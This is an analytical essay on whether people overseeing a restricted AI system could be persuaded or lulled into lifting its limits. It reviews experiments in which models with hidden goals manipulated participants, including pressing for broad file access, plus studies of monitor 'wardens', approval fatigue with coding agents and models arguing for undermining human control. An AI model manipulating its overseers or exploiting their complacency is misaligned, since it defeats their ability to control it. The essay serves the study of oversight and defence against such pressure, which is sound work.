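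The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The researchers chose 87 of them through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically already had about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

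| Persuader | Average shift in views, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. AI still led them by 4.1 points in the next experiment. The researchers found no individual who reliably beat AI's average.

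AI lost its lead only when the researchers shortened and delayed its messages. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When AI was held to about 55 words and a similar delay, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims closely tracked how far people moved. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A keeper who trusts their own sense of when a system is lying may therefore be badly mistaken.

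A company could apply this result by capping the length and speed of a restricted system's messages to its overseers. The system would then be about as persuasive as a champion debater, which is an improvement but still leaves the overseers poorly protected. The cap would also slow useful work, unless it applied only to discussion of the restrictions.

Most participants had no particular reason to resist. Those who initially opposed the proposal are closer to a keeper who intends to refuse. Among them, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew the issue well and 7.0 points among less informed participants. The text format probably helped AI, since the human persuaders had to type every message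 and could not paste in prepared answers.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they think, at least when the most they can lose is £1.

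When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A waiting period might therefore give a keeper time to return to their original judgement. The follow-up does not show how long the wait would need to be, because it did not measure the effect after a day or a week. A system that continued talking to the keeper could also renew the effect.

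### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. A system might instead try to influence the people who oversee it by working its case into ordinary conversations over weeks or months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach on the topic of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The participants were 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

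Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden effect was building up.

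The hidden attempts had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even participants who received the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings moved no further than the rest. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a hidden attempt, compared with 212 in an open one.

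The keepers of a restricted system discuss its work every day, and often its limits, so the system would seldom lack an opening to persuade them. The weakness of brief asides would still protect them, unless the system could argue at length without arousing suspicion. Participants noticed even the restrained version. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. A keeper whose job includes watching for persuasion would probably notice sooner. Hidden persuasion also has to appear in what the system writes, so outside auditors can search the record for it.

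Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. They point out that such training can make models more persuasive, so a determined developer might build a chatbot that moves people further.

### From opinions to decisions

A keeper has to make a decision, and people do not always act on a change of opinion. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four practical choices after talking to an AI assistant: which candidate to hire, which business strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. In the coding task, the goal was permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. The assistant, Google's small,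 fast Gemini 3 Flash model, achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time when participants had no protection.

The request for file access resembles a real safety restriction more closely than the opinion experiments do, because the participant controlled what an AI system could access. But this was an online study, and participants who granted the request lost little or nothing. The 65.4% also includes anyone who would have made the same choice without encouragement, so it may overstate how many decisions the assistant changed. Giving the assistant a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge did not significantly improve its success rate.

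Google DeepMind ran a much larger study of both beliefs and actions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, and others read one-sided information cards. They could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus.

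The model outperformed the cards most clearly on investments, where it changed more minds and got more people to stake money. Its advantage was smaller on public policy and smallest on health. In one comparison on health, the cards did better than the model at strengthening beliefs that people already held. This may not mean that a keeper would be hard to persuade with a medical argument, because the health cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. An experiment on one kind of decision is therefore a poor guide to another, and deciding whether to release an AI system is not much like choosing a supplement.

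The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, for one group of participants, also told it to use manipulative techniques. On public policy, this instruction raised the share of replies containing such techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but had no detectable effect on what people believed or did. Participants were less persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, which fits the idea that threats are the easiest form of persuasion to resist. A company that only checked its system's messages for manipulative language could miss most of the danger, because a system can be just as persuasive when it uses little such language.

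### Disclosure, warnings and advisory models

Since August 2026 the European Union has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. Participants' views moved 12.6 points out of 100 without a label identifying the chatbot as AI and 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98% of each group recognised that they were talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave few of them new information. Views moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue and that it would conceal its aim.

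A company could not disclose an AI system's hidden aims if nobody knew what they were, but a general warning may work about as well as a specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Grok 4.5. They warned some participants that people can set up AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in participants' political views by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI.

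Keepers should therefore start with an advantage over ordinary users, because anyone who knows why a system is restricted has already been warned. But about half of the effect remained even when participants had read the warning just before the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it, and a keeper might see the same notice every day for years.

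It is also unclear whether warned participants became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just discounted everything the model wrote. Keepers who discounted everything would be slower to lift a restriction when the system presented sound evidence that it was no longer needed.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a warning that responds to the conversation. A second AI model, called a warden, read each exchange and privately advised the participant when it found signs of manipulation. It could not block messages or overrule the participant. The assistant with a hidden goal achieved that goal 30.4% of the time with the warden and 65.4% without it. Its success rate fell by 39 percentage points on the file request and by 19 points on hiring, though the hiring result could be due to chance. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the assistant. This is encouraging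 because a company may have no second model as capable as the one it wants to restrain.

When the assistant had no hidden goal, participants made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often if a warden was advising them. This figure may overstate the harm. In the file task, for example, warned participants often offered the honest assistant a few specific files instead of a whole folder, which is arguably more secure.

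Whether the warden is worth having depends on how often a system is hostile and how bad each kind of mistake is. The warden prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 hostile conversations and causes about 9 in every 100 honest ones. If all these mistakes were equally bad, the warden would be worth having only if more than about one conversation in five was hostile. If giving way to a hostile system were 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing an honest one, about one hostile conversation in 400 would be enough.

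A 30% success rate is still far too high if a single lapse is enough to release a dangerous system. Over three independent attempts, the system would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, which is roughly the assistant's success rate in a single attempt without a warden. An advisory model can therefore support a rule that several people must agree, but it is a weak substitute for that rule.

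### Whether models argue for fewer restrictions unprompted

In the experiments on human participants, researchers gave a model a side to argue or a goal to pursue. A restricted system would pose this kind of threat only if somebody gave it similar instructions or it argued for its own freedom without being told to.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, told ten models from 2024 and 2025 to argue for various claims, including some in favour of AI undermining human control, to another AI model playing the listener. Most of the models complied. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from 2025 refused some of the requests about human control. Much newer models have since replaced all ten. The test measured whether the models followed instructions, so it cannot show what they would have argued for without being told what to argue.

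Models sometimes push their own opinions without being told to persuade. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. They first made each model choose a side on 220 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Then, in fresh conversations, they posed as a user who already leaned one way and asked for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's own choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

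On public policy, three of the six models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 argued for its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. All six could argue either side convincingly when asked, so the researchers attribute the differences to training. Developers could presumably train a model to keep its opinions out of its advice, or at least to disclose them. The researchers also found an internal signal that tracked whether the model disagreed with the user. Pushing against it reversed the advice in two of the three models whose internal workings they could access.

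A keeper's main concern is which side the model favours. Twenty of the 220 questions asked how far people should trust or rely on AI assistants. A model's answers to these might indicate whether it would favour looser restrictions, but preferring an AI's advice to a confident friend's is very different from connecting a system to a laboratory.

Studies of whether models favour AI in general are also inconclusive. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when asked to recommend options in various fields. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found no consistent preference for AI. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour themselves, and says future models might bring a bias towards their own operation into goal-directed tasks. It leaves open whether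 this bias could develop into goals that nobody assigned. All the models in these three studies date from February 2026 or earlier.

A model's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios involving tasks such as bargaining, selling and sorting email. The models' rankings by how much they manipulated were almost unrelated across the first five tasks, with an average correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. A developer that wants to know whether its model would argue for its own release therefore has to test that situation directly.

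### How a real keeper would differ

No published experiment appears to have tested trained keepers who have real authority over a restriction, face serious consequences if they are wrong, and could gain a real benefit by giving way. The closest evidence comes from simulations that Wachowiak and colleagues ran alongside their study of people. Some of these concern AI containment and the release of a model, but AI models played the keepers. Across all 14 scenarios, capable models with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, about half the rate against human participants, although the scenarios and models were not all the same. Simulations may therefore make real keepers look more resistant than they are.

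A real keeper's situation would differ from the experiments in several ways, and the differences push in opposite directions:

| Difference from the experiments | Likely effect on the chance of giving way | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper knows the subject and why the restriction exists | Lower | AI had a smaller lead with informed people, and warnings roughly halved its effect |
| The keeper must answer for a disaster | Lower | People probably examine an argument more carefully when a mistake could cost lives or their career |
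| The keeper can consult colleagues and run outside checks | Lower for false claims, uncertain for true ones | Participants decided alone after a short chat, but a check can also confirm the system's case |
| Nobody has told the system to persuade | Lower, unless it has its own reasons | The experiments on people gave the model a side or a goal |
| The system offers a large, real benefit | Higher | Participants could refuse at almost no cost to anyone |
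| The system can keep trying for months | Probably higher | Each conversation is another chance, though eight weeks of brief asides achieved little |
| The system understands the subject far better than the keeper | Higher | The keeper may be unable to find the flaw in a bad argument |

The size of the benefit may be the most important difference, and it is the hardest to judge from existing evidence. The donation experiment came closest to including a benefit, because a real charity received the money. But the charity received at most £1 from each person, and donating endangered nobody. In the medical case, many lives would be at stake whichever way the keeper decided.

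Researchers could safely test whether an AI system's arguments add to the pressure created by the benefit itself. They could put trained reviewers in charge of a real restriction that would be harmless to lift, and promise a hospital a large donation if the reviewers lifted it within several weeks. Some reviewers would hear the case for lifting it from an AI system, and others would only know about the donation. If both groups gave way equally often, that would mean they were responding to the donation rather than the AI's arguments, and preventing a system from talking to the people who oversee it would not help much.

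## What a useful system does to its users' judgement and vigilance

A system's benefits can sway the people responsible for restricting it, even if the system never argues for its release. Some will accept more risk for a greater benefit, which is often reasonable. Others will come to believe the risk is smaller, which is a mistake unless the benefit is itself evidence of safety. People who use a helpful system every day also tend to check it less.

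### How a benefit changes the risk people accept and see

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people accept for a given benefit. He compared activities such as hunting, driving and commercial flying, measuring risk by deaths per hour of exposure and benefit by the money people spent on the activity or gained from it. He concluded that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those they do not. In the medical case, patients would choose the treatment, but most of the people an accident could kill would have had no say.

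Starr inferred these preferences from records. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a commentary on his curves, contrasts this method with surveys. Records show which risks a society lives with, but people may live with a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot avoid it. Starr also had only a few activities and rough estimates of their benefits, so the exact cubic relationship between risk and benefit deserves little weight.

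In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) cite several surveys in which the more benefit people saw in a technology, the less risk they saw in it. For example, people tended to rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes as the reverse. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because societies ban activities that are dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues proposed that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

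To test this, they asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read only about large benefits, such as nuclear power's independence from imported fuel. The other groups read that the benefits were small, the risks large or the risks small. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, more often than it moved the opposite way (23%) or stayed the same (31%).

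*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about large benefits lowered their risk ratings by an average of 0.62 points out of ten. Contrary to the original prediction, reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. The result for large benefits is the relevant one for a restricted system that offers a cure. Neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause, because readers might have reasoned, for instance, that a technology society depends on must be well managed.

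Hurry may make the confusion worse. In another experiment, Finucane and her co-authors gave some of 54 Australian students about five seconds for each rating and the rest unlimited time. For a typical technology or activity, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. The difference was smaller, and of borderline statistical significance, when the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings. A keeper who hears that 137 people die every day will probably also feel hurried.

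A keeper who makes this mistake counts the benefit twice, once as lives saved and again as a lower estimate of the danger. In the break-even calculation, a year of testing in which 50,000 people die waiting for the cure is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 100,000 lives. If excitement about the cure leads the keeper to guess 0.04 points instead, testing seems to save only 40,000, and the keeper lifts the restriction. Ratings on a ten-point scale cannot show whether real keepers would change their estimates that much. A company could guard against this mistake at little expense by getting its risk estimates from people who do not yet know what the system offers.

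### Giving up a benefit once held

People also tend to mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some participants a coffee mug and asked the lowest price they would accept for it. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the typical chooser would take $3.12 instead of one.

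The mug result has not always held up. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between owners' and buyers' prices disappeared when they trained participants in the pricing method, let them practise and kept their answers anonymous. The broader tendency has better support from a 2024 analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues, which combined 607 estimates from 150 papers and found that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

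Loss aversion makes people prefer the existing arrangement, so at first it favours keeping the restriction. Suppose a restriction causes 50,000 deaths a year by delaying treatment, but is also expected to prevent deaths from accidents. A decision-maker who weighs losses and gains equally would want the restriction if it prevented more than 50,000 deaths a year. One who counts losses double would lift an existing restriction only if it prevented fewer than 25,000, because the extra accident deaths would feel like a loss. Once it was lifted, the same person would restore it only if it prevented more than 100,000, because the deaths from delayed treatment would now feel like the loss. Between 25,000 and 100,000, they would leave the current arrangement in place.

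A trial period therefore produces evidence and changes which choice feels like a loss. Going back is also expensive once hospitals have reorganised around the system.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI met this kind of resistance when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that some users had come to regard as a friend or partner. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested on Reddit and other sites. Some wrote that they were grieving for a companion, and others had lost a tool that suited their writing or work. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later wrote that suddenly withdrawing a model people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

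OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a single system that would replace a confusing menu of models. Withdrawing GPT-4o was not a safety measure, so bringing it back did not lift a safety restriction. It did affect safety, because subscribers who returned to GPT-4o were using a model more prone to flattery than GPT-5. OpenAI reported that on a test designed to provoke flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

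OpenAI did take two safety measures around the same time. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. In September it began routing users' emotionally sensitive messages to a more cautious model, even if they had selected GPT-4o. Users also protested against this, but OpenAI explained the practice and kept it.

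OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice and despite new protests. The first protest had kept the model available for about six more months. By the time it was retired, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

Users' attachment to a model can evidently change a company's decision quickly, without any plan on the model's part. But there were other causes in August 2025. Altman said that a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 had made the new model seem much less capable on its first day, so some of the complaints were about quality. The decision was also easy to reverse, and bringing the old model back pleased paying customers. The September dispute is closer to the situation of a keeper under pressure, and the company did not give in then.

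### Why people stop watching a reliable system

People responsible for a restriction can leave it in place but stop enforcing it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get little practice, so their skills fade, yet they must handle the problems the designers could not solve. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

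Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in 2010 and found that automation complacency, the reduced checking of a system that has worked well, appears mostly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice did not eliminate it. In an experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people handled a simulated flight while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. The problem went away when monitoring the gauges was their only task. This is a reason for the company in the medical case to give its reviewers no other work, though a reviewer who sees a faulty design once a year may still struggle to stay alert.

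In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these findings to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens a person's ability to oversee it. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them. As the agent takes over more of the work, users lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. Even experienced programmers have been content to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code that passes its tests is correct.

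The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so approvals that users give without thinking could teach a later model that harmful actions are acceptable. The argument relies on other people's studies, some of which looked at essay writing or chatbots rather than supervising agents. Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to build deliberate pauses into their agents, and employers to rotate overseers and give them regular practice in using their skills.

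### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Most of the data on real oversight comes from programming agents, because they often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

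Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the increase in automatic approval may have other explanations. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may not have found the setting, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

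The interruptions may also have little to do with safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents and asked why they intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user who interrupts often may therefore be checking the quality of the work closely while paying very little attention to danger.

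The same survey asked about seven kinds of agent action, including deleting things, reading passwords and connecting to the internet. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was similar, at 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve requests without close review than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on systems that could injure people or disrupt operations approved without close review more often than others. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but the results do not suggest that understanding the danger is enough to make people careful.

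The usual explanation for lax checking is approval fatigue, which means approving requests without reading them after many similar ones have proved harmless. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people check depends partly on time pressure, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Requests can also be too obscure to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approval permits whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval had played a part in 80 of the 290 reported file problems that the study examined. The study looked only at reported problems, so it cannot show how often automatic approval does harm.

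Anthropic tested people's vigilance by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them its purpose. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second AI model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

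The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been clicking fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature it had decided to make the default. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is too wide for small flaws in the study's design to explain. The automatic reviewer still let 116 dangerous commands through.

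### Asking less often

If too many requests make people careless, sending fewer might restore their vigilance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes one way to do this, a mode in which the user reviews and edits the agent's whole plan before it starts. Another is to let users set standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules on 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

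One group of users approved or refused every action themselves. A model allowed some actions for the second group and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model decides some | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
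| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people with standing rules had the weakest protection, about 20 percentage points below those who decided every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made its request. They then usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

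Fatigue cannot explain this result, because the people who answered more requests were more careful. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test that. It also lasted only about 11 minutes, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group separately after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. For a restricted AI system, the result would suggest that a rule requiring the keeper's approval protects people only to the extent that the keeper is willing to refuse when a request comes.

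### Carelessness or earned trust

Fewer checks can also be sensible, but the record needed to justify them depends on how much a fault would cost. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds of a programmer's time, worth about 30 cents, and always catches a fault. If a fault would cost $100 to repair, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 0.3%. After 1,000 actions without a fault, the programmer can be fairly confident that the chance is lower than that, and can reasonably stop checking. But if a fault would cost $1 million, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.3 in a million, and the programmer would need about 10 million faultless actions to justify stopping.

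The 97% approval rate does not show which of these is going on. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who read none of them would approve 100%. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, the figures to collect are how many dangerous requests people catch and how many harmless ones they refuse. Other signs would help to separate the two explanations:

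| What to measure | If people have good reason to trust the system | If people have become careless |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangerous requests they catch | Stays high | Falls as harmless requests accumulate |
| Which checks they drop | Those on cheap, reversible actions | Those on all kinds of action |
| Response to a new model or a new kind of task | They check more for a while | They carry on as before |
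| Other protection | They add backups or limit the system's access | They add nothing |

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That looks like earned trust, at least in the quality of the agent's work. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also distinguished somewhat between risks. 21% often approved the reading of passwords and other sensitive files without close review, while 36% did so for connections to the internet and outside services. But developers who gave their agents more freedom were no more likely to use other safeguards, and they tended to review requests less closely. The testers' falling refusal rate also points to carelessness, because the planted commands were just as dangerous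 late in a session as early on.

A company could test whether its own reviewers stay vigilant by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests in their real work at random times over several months. In the medical case, the manager who kept cutting the time for each review could mix in designs with a known hidden flaw. If reviewers with half an hour caught as many of these as reviewers with five hours, the cuts would have been justified for flaws of that kind.

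## How restrictions on other technologies fared when the benefit was large

Pressure on a real restriction can last for years and come from thousands of people whose lives or fortunes depend on it, whereas experiments on persuasion and oversight last minutes or weeks and their participants have little to lose. Other technologies have a longer history of such pressure than AI does. A fair comparison has to start with restrictions that stood in the way of a large benefit, whatever happened afterwards, rather than with disasters such as Challenger and the 737 MAX.

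### HIV drugs

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS wanted drugs that the FDA had not yet approved. A 1962 law required proof that a drug worked, and the protest group ACT UP said testing usually took eight to ten years, longer than most people with AIDS could expect to live. On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists gathered at the agency's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster research and approval, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) cites news reports of 176 arrests and about 550 staff staying away.

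The FDA had already started to loosen its rules. In 1987 it made it easier for doctors to use unapproved drugs on patients with immediately life-threatening diseases, though by July 1988 it had granted only one of four requests to use AIDS drugs this way. Days after the protest it announced a faster approval procedure. The activists also had an unlikely ally in the Reagan administration, which wanted looser drug rules to help the companies that developed the drugs (Stubblefield, 2026, *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation*).

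Not every group that spoke for patients liked the new procedure. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported that the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force would have preferred wider access to drugs still under test, because once a drug is on sale "there is little control over how it is dispensed". Activists also disagreed about the trials themselves. In a controlled trial, some patients must go without the new drug, and few will agree to that if they can buy it. Grossman considers this the deepest division in the movement and thinks that ambivalence about the issue, among activists and in society as a whole, helped preserve the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market.

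The slogan of the AIDS activist movement was "Access AND answers". One way to provide both was the "parallel track", under which companies gave a drug free to patients who could not join a trial while the trial continued. An ACT UP veteran recalls in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that tens of thousands of people received early drugs such as ddI and d4T this way.

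In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval, which still requires a company to prove that its drug works but lets it supply part of the proof after sales begin. The company first shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood count that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will do better. The FDA then lets the company sell the drug while running a further trial to confirm the benefit, and can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

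Accelerated approval worked very well for HIV. According to *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval* (Gould, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), thirty HIV treatments received it, and the companies met their obligations to run follow-up studies on all of them. The surrogates also turned out to predict patients' health closely, which was not obvious in advance. In the early 1990s, a European trial called Concorde found that people who took the drug AZT before they had symptoms kept higher counts of immune cells but did not live longer. Researchers later had a better surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood.

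NIH's *AIDS Drugs Have Saved 3 Million Years of Life* (2006) reports that treatment had saved an estimated 3 million years of life in the United States since 1989. In the underlying study, *The Survival Benefits of AIDS Treatment in the United States*, preventing a common pneumonia added 0.26 years to the average patient's life, while the best drug combinations brought the gain to 13.33 years.

These figures measure the value of the drugs, but the reform accounts for only part of it, since most of the drugs would have reached patients eventually. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activists with speeding up approval by two years or more. Annual AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than 25,000 between 1995 and 1997, as combination treatment spread. If those drugs had arrived two years later, tens of thousands more people would probably have died, which makes this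 one of the clearest cases in history where relaxing a restriction was justified.

### What later decades did with the reform

In 1992, Congress gave the FDA a different reason to hurry by letting it charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, by 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, and the agency promised to decide 90% of applications within ten months.

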